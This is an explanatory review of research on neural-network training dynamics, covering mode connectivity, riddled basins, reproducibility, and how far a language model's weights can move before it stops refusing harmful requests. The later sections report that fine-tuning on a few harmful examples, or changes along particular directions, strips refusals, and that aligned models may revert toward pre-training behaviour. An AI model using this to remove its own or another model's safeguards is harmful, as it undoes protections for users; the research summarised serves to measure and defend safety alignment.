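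Different training data can have the same effect as noise. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained two copies of a network from the same start on separate halves of a dataset, or on satellite images of the same places taken at different wavelengths. This often produced barriers, which larger batches or lower learning rates partly removed. They measured barriers in loss instead of error, and in some cases the loss rose only slightly along the line between the copies while accuracy fell by up to 15 percent.

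Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network on a new task, usually starts well past the sensitive period. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained image networks withstood pushes orders of magnitude larger than networks with random weights did. Language models were less predictable. When the researchers fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. Longer pre-training could also make OLMo, a larger model, more sensitive when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that too much pre-training may make a model brittle, but they did not test this.

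### Networks that differ only in the order of their units

A barrier can also appear between two networks that are identical except for the order of their units. For example, the network a₁tanh(b₁x) + a₂tanh(b₂x) with a = (2, −1) and b = (1, 3) outputs 0.53 at x = 1. Swapping the two units gives a = (−1, 2) and b = (3, 1) and leaves the output the same for every input. But halfway between these settings, a is (0.5, 0.5) and b is (2, 2), and the output at x = 1 is 0.96. If the original network fits its data, the error is likely to be higher at this midpoint than at either end.

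*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) gives the general rule. For a layer that computes σ(Wz + b), where σ acts on each unit separately, and a permutation matrix P, which reorders the units,

σ(Wz + b) = Pᵀσ(PWz + Pb).

Therefore, reordering a layer's weights with P and undoing the reordering in the next layer with Pᵀ does not change the network's output.

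In permutation matching, researchers look for the ordering of one network's units that brings it closest to another network, then measure the barrier again. A layer of 512 units has more than 10^1,000 possible orders, too many to try, so they pair units that have similar weights or activity. In the two-unit example, this recovers the original order and removes the barrier.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks trained by gradient descent lie in a single low-loss region once their units are in the right order. Their evidence came from wide, shallow networks, and they found much larger barriers in deeper ones. Ainsworth and colleagues then developed a matching method called Git Re-Basin. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) reports that this method removed the barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. However, Altıntaş and colleagues say that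 convolutional networks generally keep their barriers after matching. Both accounts can be right if whether matching removes the barrier depends on the network, for example on its width.

Swapping units can connect solutions that no path would otherwise join. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves this for linear networks. In a two-layer network whose layers are invertible square matrices, a perfect fit fixes the product of the two matrices. The determinant of the first matrix can't pass through zero without spoiling the fit, so solutions with a positive determinant form one connected piece and those with a negative determinant form another. Swapping two hidden units flips the determinant's sign, which moves the solution to the other piece. The path within a piece may be curved, so the loss may still rise along a straight line between two solutions.

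The conjecture also has a weak form, in which every pair of networks has some matching order, and a strong form, in which each network has one order that matches it to all the others at once. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the existing evidence supports only the weak form, though barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider. The same study found that a single reordering can align two networks at every stage of their training.

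Differences in neuron order do not explain the sensitive period. Kwok and colleagues used matching to reorder the neurons of copies that had diverged from identical starts, and the barriers between the copies did not shrink. Matching does not always find the best order, so a better one might still exist. But it usually removes at least part of the barrier between networks with unrelated starts, so the copies had probably learned different functions.

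### Does training return to the same weights?

To find out whether training has attractors and basins in the strict sense, one has to follow the distance between two copies of a network over time, because barriers do not show this. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) did so in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, using a network with 83 parameters that learned to sort iris flowers into three species from four measurements. Each step used the whole training set, so there was no noise. They shifted every weight by a random amount of about 10⁻⁸ and trained both the original and the shifted network.

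At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss fell steadily, while the distance between the copies rose and fell irregularly and eventually grew slowly. Making the initial shift smaller did not change this pattern. When Danovski and colleagues instead shifted the weights near the end of training, after 4,000 epochs, the distance mostly stayed flat or shrank slowly, and occasionally grew. This differs from the behavior expected near an attracting fixed point, where the distance should shrink by a roughly constant factor at every step.

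They first considered that many weights might not affect the loss and so wander at random. Such a weight should travel far in total but end close to where it began, and they found no weights like this. They think the loss function is a more plausible cause. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, even after every answer is right, so the weights keep growing.

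The loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) is a one-weight version of this. It falls as w grows but never reaches a minimum, so gradient descent keeps increasing w, more and more slowly. The gap between two copies shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Cutting the gap to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many steps, whereas near a fixed point where every step halves the gap, four steps would be enough. With more weights, copies whose weights grow in slightly different directions can also drift apart. Such training has no finite attractor for the weights to return to. Weight decay can provide one by stopping the weights from growing forever, but Danovski and colleagues did not use it.

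At a learning rate of 1, the network still learned, but the loss no longer fell at every step. The distance between copies initially grew exponentially, at an average rate of 0.33 per step. At that rate, a difference of 10⁻⁸ grows to 1 in about 56 steps. The average excludes roughly 10 percent of starting points, where the growth was too slow or did not fit an exponential, so it somewhat overstates how common chaos is.

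The one-weight network at the start of this section shows why a higher learning rate has this effect. The curvature of its loss at w = 1 is 2, so the eigenvalue there is 1 − 2η, and above η = 1 the solution repels nearby weights. At η = 1.2 the weight alternates between 0.73 and 1.14, and at higher rates its motion becomes chaotic. At a learning rate of 5, the iris network switched between nearly regular cycles and irregular bursts, and it hardly learned.

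Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially in their ResNets. A training run can be sensitive to a small change without being chaotic. In the one-weight network with η = 0.1, for example, a tiny push near w = 0 determines which basin the run ends in because the edge between two basins is nearby.

### Riddled basins in a network with four weights

Chaos does not by itself make the outcome of training unpredictable, because two copies can move apart and still stay on the same attractor. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that training can also have riddled basins, which contain no solid region. Their smallest example has two hidden units and four weights:

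f(x) = ½[v₁ tanh(√2 u₁x) + v₂ tanh(√2 u₂x)].

Full-batch gradient descent fits this network to eight random pairs of numbers.

If the two units have the same weights, they contribute equally to the output and receive identical updates, so they stay identical for the rest of training. All settings with u₁ = u₂ and v₁ = v₂ therefore form a plane that training never leaves. A second such plane contains the settings where one unit's weights are the negatives of the other's. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the two minus signs cancel and the units again contribute equally. Among randomly started runs whose weights stay bounded, most approach one of these planes.

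Dynamical systems theory gives conditions under which the basin of the first plane's attractor is riddled:

- the plane contains a chaotic attractor;
- deviations from the plane shrink on average, so a positive volume of starting points ends there;
- some repeating cycles within the attractor are exceptions, and near them deviations from the plane grow;
- at least one other attractor exists elsewhere.

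Suppose each step multiplies a deviation from the plane by 0.5 or 1.8 with equal frequency, depending on the current position of the chaotic motion within the plane. On average the deviation shrinks by about 5 percent per step. But ten factors of 1.8 in a row multiply it by 357, which turns a deviation of 0.001 into 0.36, enough to send the weights towards another attractor. A smaller deviation needs a longer run of growth. Because the motion is chaotic, starting points that lead to such runs lie close to every point of the attractor, so its basin has holes everywhere.

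Ly and Gong tested these conditions at a learning rate of 2.7. Small differences within the plane grow at an average rate of 0.119 per step, and a positive rate indicates chaos. Deviations from the plane shrink at average rates of 0.019 and 0.181, but the slower-shrinking kind still grew during 28.9 percent of all 32-step stretches, 9.8 percent of 128-step stretches and 0.7 percent of 512-step stretches. Because the exceptional cycles can be found directly in only a few systems, Ly and Gong infer from this growth that they exist, which supports the third condition numerically but does not prove it.

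They then trained the network from a grid of about four million starting points. The map of outcomes showed interwoven basins at every magnification they tried. For pairs of starting points a distance ε apart, the share with different outcomes was proportional to ε^0.08. Halving that share would require specifying the starting weights about 5,800 times more precisely. The exponent is close to the 0.086 that Kong and Lai measured in a reservoir with six memories.

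How riddled the basins are depends on the learning rate. At 0.1 they were not riddled, and at 1 they had both solid and riddled parts.

The two planes contain the same functions, because flipping the signs of both weights of one unit turns any network in the first plane into one in the second with exactly the same output. Runs that end in different planes can therefore behave the same way, and only the runs that diverge to infinity have clearly failed to learn what the others learned. Ly and Gong point out that symmetries can make different solutions behave identically, so for larger networks they also compared predictions.

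### How far the evidence reaches larger networks

The main test used a VGG-12, a 12-layer image classifier, reduced to 12,036 weights. It learned handwritten digits from a training set in which half the labels were wrong. During training, some units in the last hidden layer shrank to zero, and runs that lost the same units counted as reaching the same destination. A grid of 255 by 255 starting points led to 1,772 different destinations.

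The uncertainty exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude in ε. Even when the starting weights differed only in their last binary digit, 47.7 percent of pairs reached different solutions. Ly and Gong obtained the same exponent on a CPU, where repeated runs are identical, so random rounding differences on GPUs were not the cause.

An exponent of zero measured on a computer could result from riddled basins or from ordinary chaos followed by a choice between many attractors. Thirty epochs of this training take about 14,000 steps. If small differences grew as fast as in the iris network at a learning rate of 1, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ would reach size 1 in about 110 steps. The basins could then have solid interiors that are too small for the computer's arithmetic to resolve. Ly and Gong therefore describe their results as consistent with riddling and call it a candidate explanation.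 They also note that the map of destinations would change with longer training, so the destinations after 30 epochs may not be final attractors.

Whichever explanation is right, pairs of VGG-12s with nearly identical starts gave different predictions for about 2.9 percent of images, and smaller initial differences did not reduce this share. Most networks on the grid misclassified about 2.4 percent of test images. Two such networks would disagree on at most about 4.8 percent, and only if they never misclassified the same image, so the observed disagreement is about 60 percent of the maximum.

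Ly and Gong trained about 500,000 networks and report similar results for ResNets, BERT, other training methods, and digits with correct labels. These networks were small or trained on easy tasks, because the method needs thousands of runs per setting. When Ly and Gong fine-tuned BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive, networks with nearly identical starts disagreed on 27 percent of reviews. There are only two possible answers, so one network is wrong whenever two disagree, and the average error must have been at least 13.5 percent. A few failed runs may account for much of the disagreement, since a network that guesses at random disagrees with any other on about half the reviews.

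### Repeating a training run

Repeating a training run with the same code, data and random seed can still produce a different network. Graphics chips may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the last digits of the results from the first step onwards, and training is most sensitive to small changes at the start. The new network will usually have a similar loss, but it may make different mistakes. A hospital that has checked one network on rare cases would therefore have to check a retrained version too, even if its overall accuracy is the same.

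Training is more repeatable when it starts from a copy of the weights saved after the sensitive period, about a fifth of the way through training for ResNet-50. Runs that start from this copy reach the same low-loss region even when they see the data in different orders, and Hepburn and colleagues found that networks in the same region make the same mistakes more often. This is useful for replacing a network with one that behaves similarly, but separate random starts work better when several networks are meant to correct each other's errors. Kwok and colleagues found that pairs of ResNets with more dissimilar internal activity gave better combined predictions, though fine-tuned image transformers did not show this pattern.

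A low learning rate can also make training repeatable, but it often worsens performance. With correctly labelled digits, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 cut the disagreement between Ly and Gong's VGG-12s from 3.5 percent to about 0.4 percent. For BERT, a rate 500 times lower cut disagreement from 27 percent to 0.1 percent, but the networks learned less well. In most of the settings Ly and Gong tested, the learning rates that gave the best performance also gave the least repeatable networks.

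## Language-model safety under changes to the weights

Pre-training on a huge body of text teaches a language model to predict the next word. Further training, called alignment, then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can change them again, for example by fine-tuning the model on their own data. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how far the weights can move before an aligned model stops refusing harmful requests.

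### Random changes to four models

They tested four openly available models with 7 or 8 billion weights each: the chat version of LLaMA2, the instruction-following versions of LLaMA3 and Mistral, and Vicuna. For each model they drew a random direction d in weight space and rescaled it layer by layer:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖,

where θᵢ stands for the weights of layer i and ‖·‖ for length. They then replaced the weights θ with θ + αd̂, so α = 0.1 changes every layer by a tenth of its own length. Without the rescaling, the same step could swamp a layer with small weights and hardly affect one with large weights.

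Peng and colleagues gave the altered model the first 80 prompts of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, at 20 steps along each line and counted how many it failed to refuse. All four models refused about as often as before when their weights were close to the original. Beyond a certain distance, which differed between models, the refusals stopped almost at once. Peng and colleagues call the region within that distance a safety basin. It was wider for the version of LLaMA2 with 13 billion weights than for the one with 7 billion.

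A model could stop refusing harmful requests and still be capable. At α = −0.25, LLaMA2 correctly added up a company's spending but began to comply with a harmful request. At α = 0.25, it refused the same request but responded that the total spending was unclear. At α = ±0.5, it produced gibberish.

The count comes from a search for typical refusal phrases, so gibberish counts as a failure to refuse, and the outermost measurements are not evidence that the model gave dangerous answers. The search also wrongly counted some answers as refusals, because the pre-trained LLaMA2 sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt. Peng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with LLaMAGuard 2, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, and with a second set of prompts. The region had a similar shape each time.

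Small changes to the weights sometimes made a model safer. Four prompts designed to get around LLaMA2's refusals worked on the original weights but were much less effective on some slightly altered copies. An operator could therefore defend a model by adding a small random change to its weights before each answer, though Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could search for prompts that work on many altered copies.

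### What the VISAGE score measures

To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE, short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation":

VISAGE = average of 100 − S(α), with α uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and S(α) < 100.

Here S is the percentage of harmful prompts that the altered model fails to refuse. The limit is 0.5 because the models were completely broken beyond it. The published scores are averages over three random directions, since three gave nearly the same result as eight on LLaMA2.

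The score resembles basin stability. If every altered model refused either all prompts or none, the average without the condition S < 100 would be the percentage of sampled changes that leave the model safe, and the range from −0.5 to 0.5 would correspond to the region Q. But the condition, taken literally, excludes from the average every altered model that refuses nothing. Suppose one model refuses everything up to a distance of 0.4 and nothing beyond, while another does so only up to 0.1. Both score 100 with the condition, but they would score 80 and 20 without it. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and list the width of the region as a separate measure for future work.

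| Model | VISAGE | Prompts not refused with the original weights, of 520 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | 90.4 | 2 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 82.0 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.4 | 13 |

The last column converts the published failure rates of 0.38, 0.19, 1.15 and 2.5 percent, measured on the full AdvBench set, into numbers of prompts. The two columns rank the models almost identically. Only the LLaMA models change places, and one prompt separates them in the last column. VISAGE does spread the models out more, which would be useful if the larger gaps predicted something. (For Vicuna, the paper also gives a VISAGE of 73.3 in another place, which leaves its rank unchanged.)

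The ranking also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. LLaMA3 had no default system prompt, so Peng and colleagues used LLaMA2's, which includes instructions to give safe and honest answers. Without a system prompt, LLaMA3 scores 81.1, slightly below Mistral in the table. An older version of Mistral falls from 74.1 to 20.8 when its prompt is removed. LLaMA2's prompt lowers the newer Mistral model's score from 82.0 to 73.7, although Peng and colleagues write that this prompt improves safety universally.

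### Does the score predict damage from fine-tuning?

Peng and colleagues propose using VISAGE to estimate, before any fine-tuning, how much safety a model will lose. They tested this on LLaMA2 and Vicuna by fine-tuning both on small sets of harmful examples. With 10 examples, the share of AdvBench prompts that LLaMA2 failed to refuse rose from 0.2 to 85.2 percent, and Vicuna's rose from 2.5 to 89.2 percent. With 100 examples, the shares were 95.4 and 96.7 percent. When they mixed in an equal number of safe examples, the shares were 0.2 percent for LLaMA2 and 1.3 percent for Vicuna.

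LLaMA2 has the higher VISAGE and, as predicted, failed slightly less often each time. This is weak evidence, because two models would fall into the predicted order half the time by chance, and the failure rates before fine-tuning predict the same order. In practice, both models lost nearly all of their safety.

A later study gives mixed evidence on whether VISAGE predicts safety after fine-tuning. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) computed VISAGE over 100 directions for two newer models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct (78.5) and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (67.7). They then fine-tuned both on 3,000 ordinary instruction examples with no harmful content. Qwen ended up less safe despite its higher score, giving unsafe answers to 12.7 percent of AdvBench prompts against LLaMA's 9.8 percent. After a longer sequence of four tasks, Qwen was the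 safer model, as VISAGE would predict, averaging 36.7 percent unsafe answers against LLaMA's 44.2 percent. Bach and colleagues adjusted the range of α to each model, so it is uncertain whether the two models' scores can be compared.

Within a single model, the VISAGE score fell as unsafe answers became more common. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen's score from 78.5 to 57.0 and raised its rate of unsafe answers from 2.1 to 12.7 percent. The score may therefore be better for measuring damage to a model's safety than for predicting it.

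### Larger models and other abilities

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended the experiment to mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They added independent random noise with the same standard deviation, σ, to every weight, without adjusting for the size of each layer. Their σ is therefore not comparable with the α of Peng and colleagues.

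In models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each ability stayed level up to some amount of noise added to the weights and then collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B solved 88 percent of a set of coding problems with its original weights, 86 percent with noise of 0.002, 45 percent at 0.005 and none at 0.006. In Mistral, safety withstood much less noise than general knowledge did. In Llama and Qwen, the two withstood about the same amount, and coding was the most fragile.

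The flat region grew with model size. The smallest of six Qwen2.5 models, with half a billion weights, declined smoothly and had no flat region. The region was nearly twice as wide in the model with 32 billion weights as in the one with 7 billion. Chen and colleagues also saw the region widen during training in a small model of their own.

A few random lines cannot represent a space with billions of dimensions, so a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B used 100,000 random samples. The share that left the AdvBench score unchanged gave an exact confidence bound. With 99 percent confidence, more than 90 percent of random directions are fully safe at a noise scale of 0.01. At 0.02, the figure is 65 percent.

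The scale of 0.01 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In the published measurements, the same model keeps a perfect safety score only up to 0.001 and has lost its coding ability by 0.006. The test is better evidence that most random directions behave alike than of how far the flat region extends.

### Is the sharp edge an effect of the scoring?

Pass-fail scoring can make a gradual change in refusals look sudden. Suppose the log-odds that a model refuses a certain request are 4 − 16α under noise of size α. The probability of refusal then falls from 98 percent at α = 0 to 69 percent at 0.2, 50 percent at 0.25 and 31 percent at 0.3. If the model always gives the more likely answer, it refuses every time below 0.25 and never above it.

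Chen and colleagues' data support this objection. When they scored Qwen2.5-7B by the probability it assigns to correct answers, the curve was smooth and had no flat region. Peng and colleagues had found that abilities such as algebra decline gradually, and concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. Chen and colleagues attribute this disagreement to scoring, because those ability tests used probabilities while the safety tests used generated answers. Mathematics and coding also show flat regions when scored by generated answers.

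They reply that thresholds are only part of the explanation. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for help with a crime, once with its original weights and nine times with noise added to them, and always took the most likely next word so that only the noise could change the answer. The wording changed, but all ten answers were refusals. If the noise had been too small to change any choice of word, the ten answers would have been identical.

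This rules out the simplest form of the objection. But the scoring still has a threshold between answers that refuse and answers that comply, because many different sentences count as a refusal. The probability of refusing could fall steadily while every observed answer remains a refusal.

The sharp drop still shows that most of the 80 prompts fail at about the same distance. If their thresholds were widely scattered, the percentage of refusals would fall gradually. The loss of refusals is real for a user whatever its cause, but the scoring affects how much warning there is. A count of refusals can stay perfect until just before the edge, while the probability of refusal would already be falling.

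### One bad direction among seven billion

Adding random noise to the weights measures the effect of moving them in an average direction. Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction by adjusting a change of fixed length to do as much damage as possible. In every model, the score for every ability collapsed at the smallest length they plotted.

A large gap between random and worst-case changes is a consequence of the number of weights. Suppose a model has N weights and its loss rises along only one direction. A random step of length R spreads its squared length evenly over all N directions, so each direction receives about R²/N. The step therefore moves the weights along the harmful direction by only about

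R/√N.

If a model has N = 7 billion weights and a single harmful direction, a typical random step has to be about √N, or 84,000, times longer than a step straight along that direction to do the same damage. With k equally harmful directions, the ratio is √(N/k), which is about 84 for a million directions and 10 if they make up one percent of the total. The number of harmful directions is unknown, but a model that stays safe under large random changes to its weights could still become unsafe after a much smaller change along a harmful direction.

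Chen and colleagues measured how far several versions of Qwen2.5-7B are from the standard aligned version. The first row gives the length of random noise at a scale of 0.003, which they use as the basin's radius.

| Change to the aligned model | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise at scale 0.003 | 251 |
| Its developer's version for long texts | 152 |
| The pre-trained model before alignment | 26 |
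| Fine-tuning on general instructions, higher learning rate | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.07 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays within the basin and therefore preserves a model's abilities. But the pre-trained model, which hasn't yet learned to refuse harmful requests, also lies within the basin's radius, at about a tenth of that distance. Random noise of length 251 moves the weights only about 0.003 along the line back to the pre-trained model, roughly a hundredth of a percent of the way. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the weights by only about 1/3,500 of the radius, yet they found that safety collapses quickly in that direction while the other abilities survive. Distance alone therefore can't establish that a change is safe.

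The direction of ordinary fine-tuning lies between the two extremes. Safety held about as far in the direction of the developer's long-text version as under random noise, but less far in the direction of the general instruction examples. Chen and colleagues also compared two directions from an earlier study, in which training a model to write code with hidden security flaws had made it give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. The region for safety was much narrower in the direction of the flawed code than in the direction of secure code, while the region for general knowledge was similar in both, so a model can leave the safe region with its other abilities intact.

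The same geometry limits what anyone can prove from random tests. Chen and colleagues adapt a theorem from work on altered inputs. Let p be the average safety score, between 0 and 1, of a model with noise of scale σ on its weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance D in any direction, the average score with noise afterwards is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the bound falls to 0.5 when D reaches 0.0038. This is about 65,000 times shorter than the noise itself, and every fine-tuning run they measured moved the weights further. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed region is too small to cover ordinary fine-tuning.

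### A narrow safe region

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two directions in LLaMA2's weight space. One runs from the unaligned model to the aligned one, and the other is where harmful fine-tuning moves the weights. The model stayed safe over a much longer distance along the first than along the second, and they call this result a narrow safety basin.

Peng and colleagues also argue that harmful changes are unusually close to perpendicular to the alignment direction. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0 for a right angle. The cosine averaged 0.0006 for harmful fine-tuning and 0.0085 for random directions. But a formula they cite gives an expected value of only about 0.00001 for random directions among 7 billion weights. The reported figure for random directions is nearly 900 times larger, so they probably did not compute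 the cosine over all the weights as one long list, and the comparison is hard to interpret.

Almost every direction in weight space is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, including the random ones that models tolerate well, so being perpendicular can't be what makes a change harmful. The finding of a narrow region applies to the particular directions that harmful fine-tuning takes.

The fine-tuning method based on this idea nevertheless reduced harmful answers. It penalizes any change to the weights that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. When LLaMA2 was fine-tuned this way on data in which up to a fifth of the examples were harmful, it gave harmful answers to an average of 4.1 percent of test requests, compared with 21.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. It learned its new task equally well. The penalty may help simply because it keeps most of the weights from moving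 far.

### Nothing moves the weights back

These regions are ranges of weight changes that a model's safety can tolerate, not basins of attraction. When Peng and colleagues altered a model's weights, the weights stayed at their new values and the model continued to refuse harmful requests. An altered model may still correct itself later in a conversation, but this does not restore its original weights.

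Successive changes to the weights add up. After n independent random steps of length r, the weights are about r√n from where they started, so if each step is a tenth of the distance to the edge of the basin, they reach it in about a hundred steps. Repeated fine-tuning can get there sooner, because its steps may point in similar directions.

Training a model to work across a wider region of weights does not make the weights tend to return after they are changed. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model this way by adding random noise to its weights. After fine-tuning on new instructions, its loss on the original kind of text rose from 2.97 to 3.37, while a conventionally trained model's loss rose from 2.94 to 3.49. The noise made the model more tolerant of change, but the experiment did not test refusals.

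During fine-tuning, an update rule acts on the weights and can include a restoring force. The penalty in *AsFT*, for example, pulls the weights back towards the alignment direction, but only until training stops.

### Does further training restore pre-training behaviour?

Further training might also involve an unintended restoring force towards the behaviour a model had before alignment. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are elastic in this sense. It distinguishes resistance, the tendency of a pre-trained model to keep its original behaviour during alignment, from rebound, in which a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster when trained in the opposite direction.

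Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses text, since better predictions allow shorter codes. Let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller set of new examples. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. As the new set grows, both measures rise, at rates related by

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

where l = |D₃|/|D₂|, k = |D₁|/|D₂|, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". If there is 10,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer one, which corresponds to the larger dataset, stretches less.

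The comparison with springs suggests more than the theorem establishes. A stretched spring contracts when released, but a model's weights do not change after training stops. The theorem predicts that the fit to both datasets gets worse, so the model loses alignment rapidly but does not move towards its pre-training behaviour. The theorem also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas fine-tuning normally uses only the new examples, and it assumes that the data in each set follow a particular statistical distribution.

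The experiments come closer to showing a pull back towards pre-training behaviour. When Ji and colleagues trained aligned models further, performance fell rapidly until the models were close to their pre-training behaviour, then much more slowly. Bach and colleagues summarise the results as showing that models with more alignment training performed better at first but deteriorated faster when trained on opposing examples. A simple push towards bad behaviour would explain the fall, but it doesn't obviously explain why the fall slows near the pre-training behaviour.

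Ji and colleagues found that larger models revert more strongly, but Chen and colleagues expect larger models to be more robust to fine-tuning because their flat regions are wider. Both could be true if random noise and fine-tuning test different things, as the geometry suggests. A larger model spreads random noise over more directions, but this does not protect it from a change aimed in one of them. The fine-tuning experiments are more direct evidence on this question, because Chen and colleagues infer robustness from width.

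Bach and colleagues looked for the pull in ordinary fine-tuning with harmless examples. They ranked the examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly each one would change the weights, and trained a model on each of three sets of 3,000: examples with high gradients, examples with medium gradients, and examples chosen at random. They then measured how far each model's predictions were from those of the pre-trained model and those of the aligned model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree.

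| Model | Examples | Unsafe answers | Divergence from pre-trained model | Divergence from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | High gradient | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Middling gradient | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | High gradient | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Middling gradient | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

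In both models, the examples that damaged safety most also left the predictions closest to the pre-trained model's. The reversion was partial at most, since even the worst-affected LLaMA remained much closer to the aligned model than to the pre-trained one. The table does not give the divergence between the aligned and pre-trained models before fine-tuning, which is needed to tell how far each model had moved back.

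Bach and colleagues checked whether high-gradient examples push the weights towards their pre-trained values. These examples did so slightly more than others in some parts of the final layer, but there was no difference in the middle layers. The researchers describe this as preliminary support and call the relationship complex.

The high-gradient examples had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens (words or parts of words), while aligned models tend to give long ones. Training on these examples teaches a model to drop the style it acquired during alignment, and it may lose some of its refusals as well. If so, the short answers would move the model closer to its pre-training behaviour without any pull in that direction, whatever the size of the pre-training data. One could test between the two explanations by fine-tuning on long, conversational answers and checking whether the model still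 reverts.

Choosing examples with moderate gradients helped, whichever explanation is correct. Over four successive tasks, it reduced unsafe answers from 36.7 to 10.2 percent for Qwen and from 44.2 to 18.3 percent for LLaMA. Both rates were still several times higher than before fine-tuning.

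## Whether a language model recovers during a conversation

The weights of a language model in use are frozen, but the text it works on keeps changing. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text:

xₜ₊₁ = (xₜ, w), with w drawn from p(w | xₜ).

Here xₜ is the text so far and w is the new token. Each output becomes part of the next input, so generation is a dynamical process. Its state is the text and the activations the model computes from it. Unlike the iterated maps in earlier sections, this process usually involves a random draw, and a user occasionally adds text.

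A disturbance can enter through the activations or through the text. If the activations change but the program still draws the same token, recomputing the activations from the text removes the disturbance. A token that has entered the text remains part of the model's input at every later step. Recovery in the text therefore means that the model resumes its intended behaviour with the disturbance still in its input.

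### Stable regions in the activations

To produce a token, a model passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the list. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested how strongly the final result depends on this list. They recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token of two prompts, giving two lists, A and B. They then reran the first prompt with A replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the residual stream after the last layer moved.

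In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and differed only in the last word, "very" or "in". As α rose, the output of a Qwen2 model with half a billion weights barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues use the term "stable regions" for the areas where the output stays nearly constant. When the prompts meant nearly the same thing, as with a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at an even rate. They conclude that such prompts share a region, but this is less certain because they divided every distance by the distance between the two endpoints, which hides whether the total change was small.

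In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages, the jump was sharper in larger models (up to 7 billion weights) and sharpened during training. Untrained networks showed almost no jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. They did not measure the size of the regions directly.

They also mapped two-dimensional slices of the residual stream, colouring each point by how closely its output resembled those of three reference points. The maps look like the basin maps of reservoir networks, but their stable regions are not basins of attraction. A language model's layers run only once per token and each applies a different rule, so no repeated update carries a deviation all the way to zero. Inside a stable region, the later layers do shrink small deviations, which makes the output tolerant of them.

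### Self-repair after the loss of a component

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, made a larger change by disabling a whole layer. They used a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a certain person plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, with its output on other prompts. Then they measured the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked highest. (A logit is a score that the model converts into a probability.)

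When a layer was disabled, later layers made up for part of the lost logit. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, a later attention layer increased its contribution. Some late layers that normally lower the logit of the favoured token also lowered it less. For the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. If such a layer adds 10 to the logit, disabling it lowers the logit by only about 3.

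On average, compensation was incomplete for every layer past the 13th of 32. It was still predictable at layer 23, where the layer's own contribution explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation.

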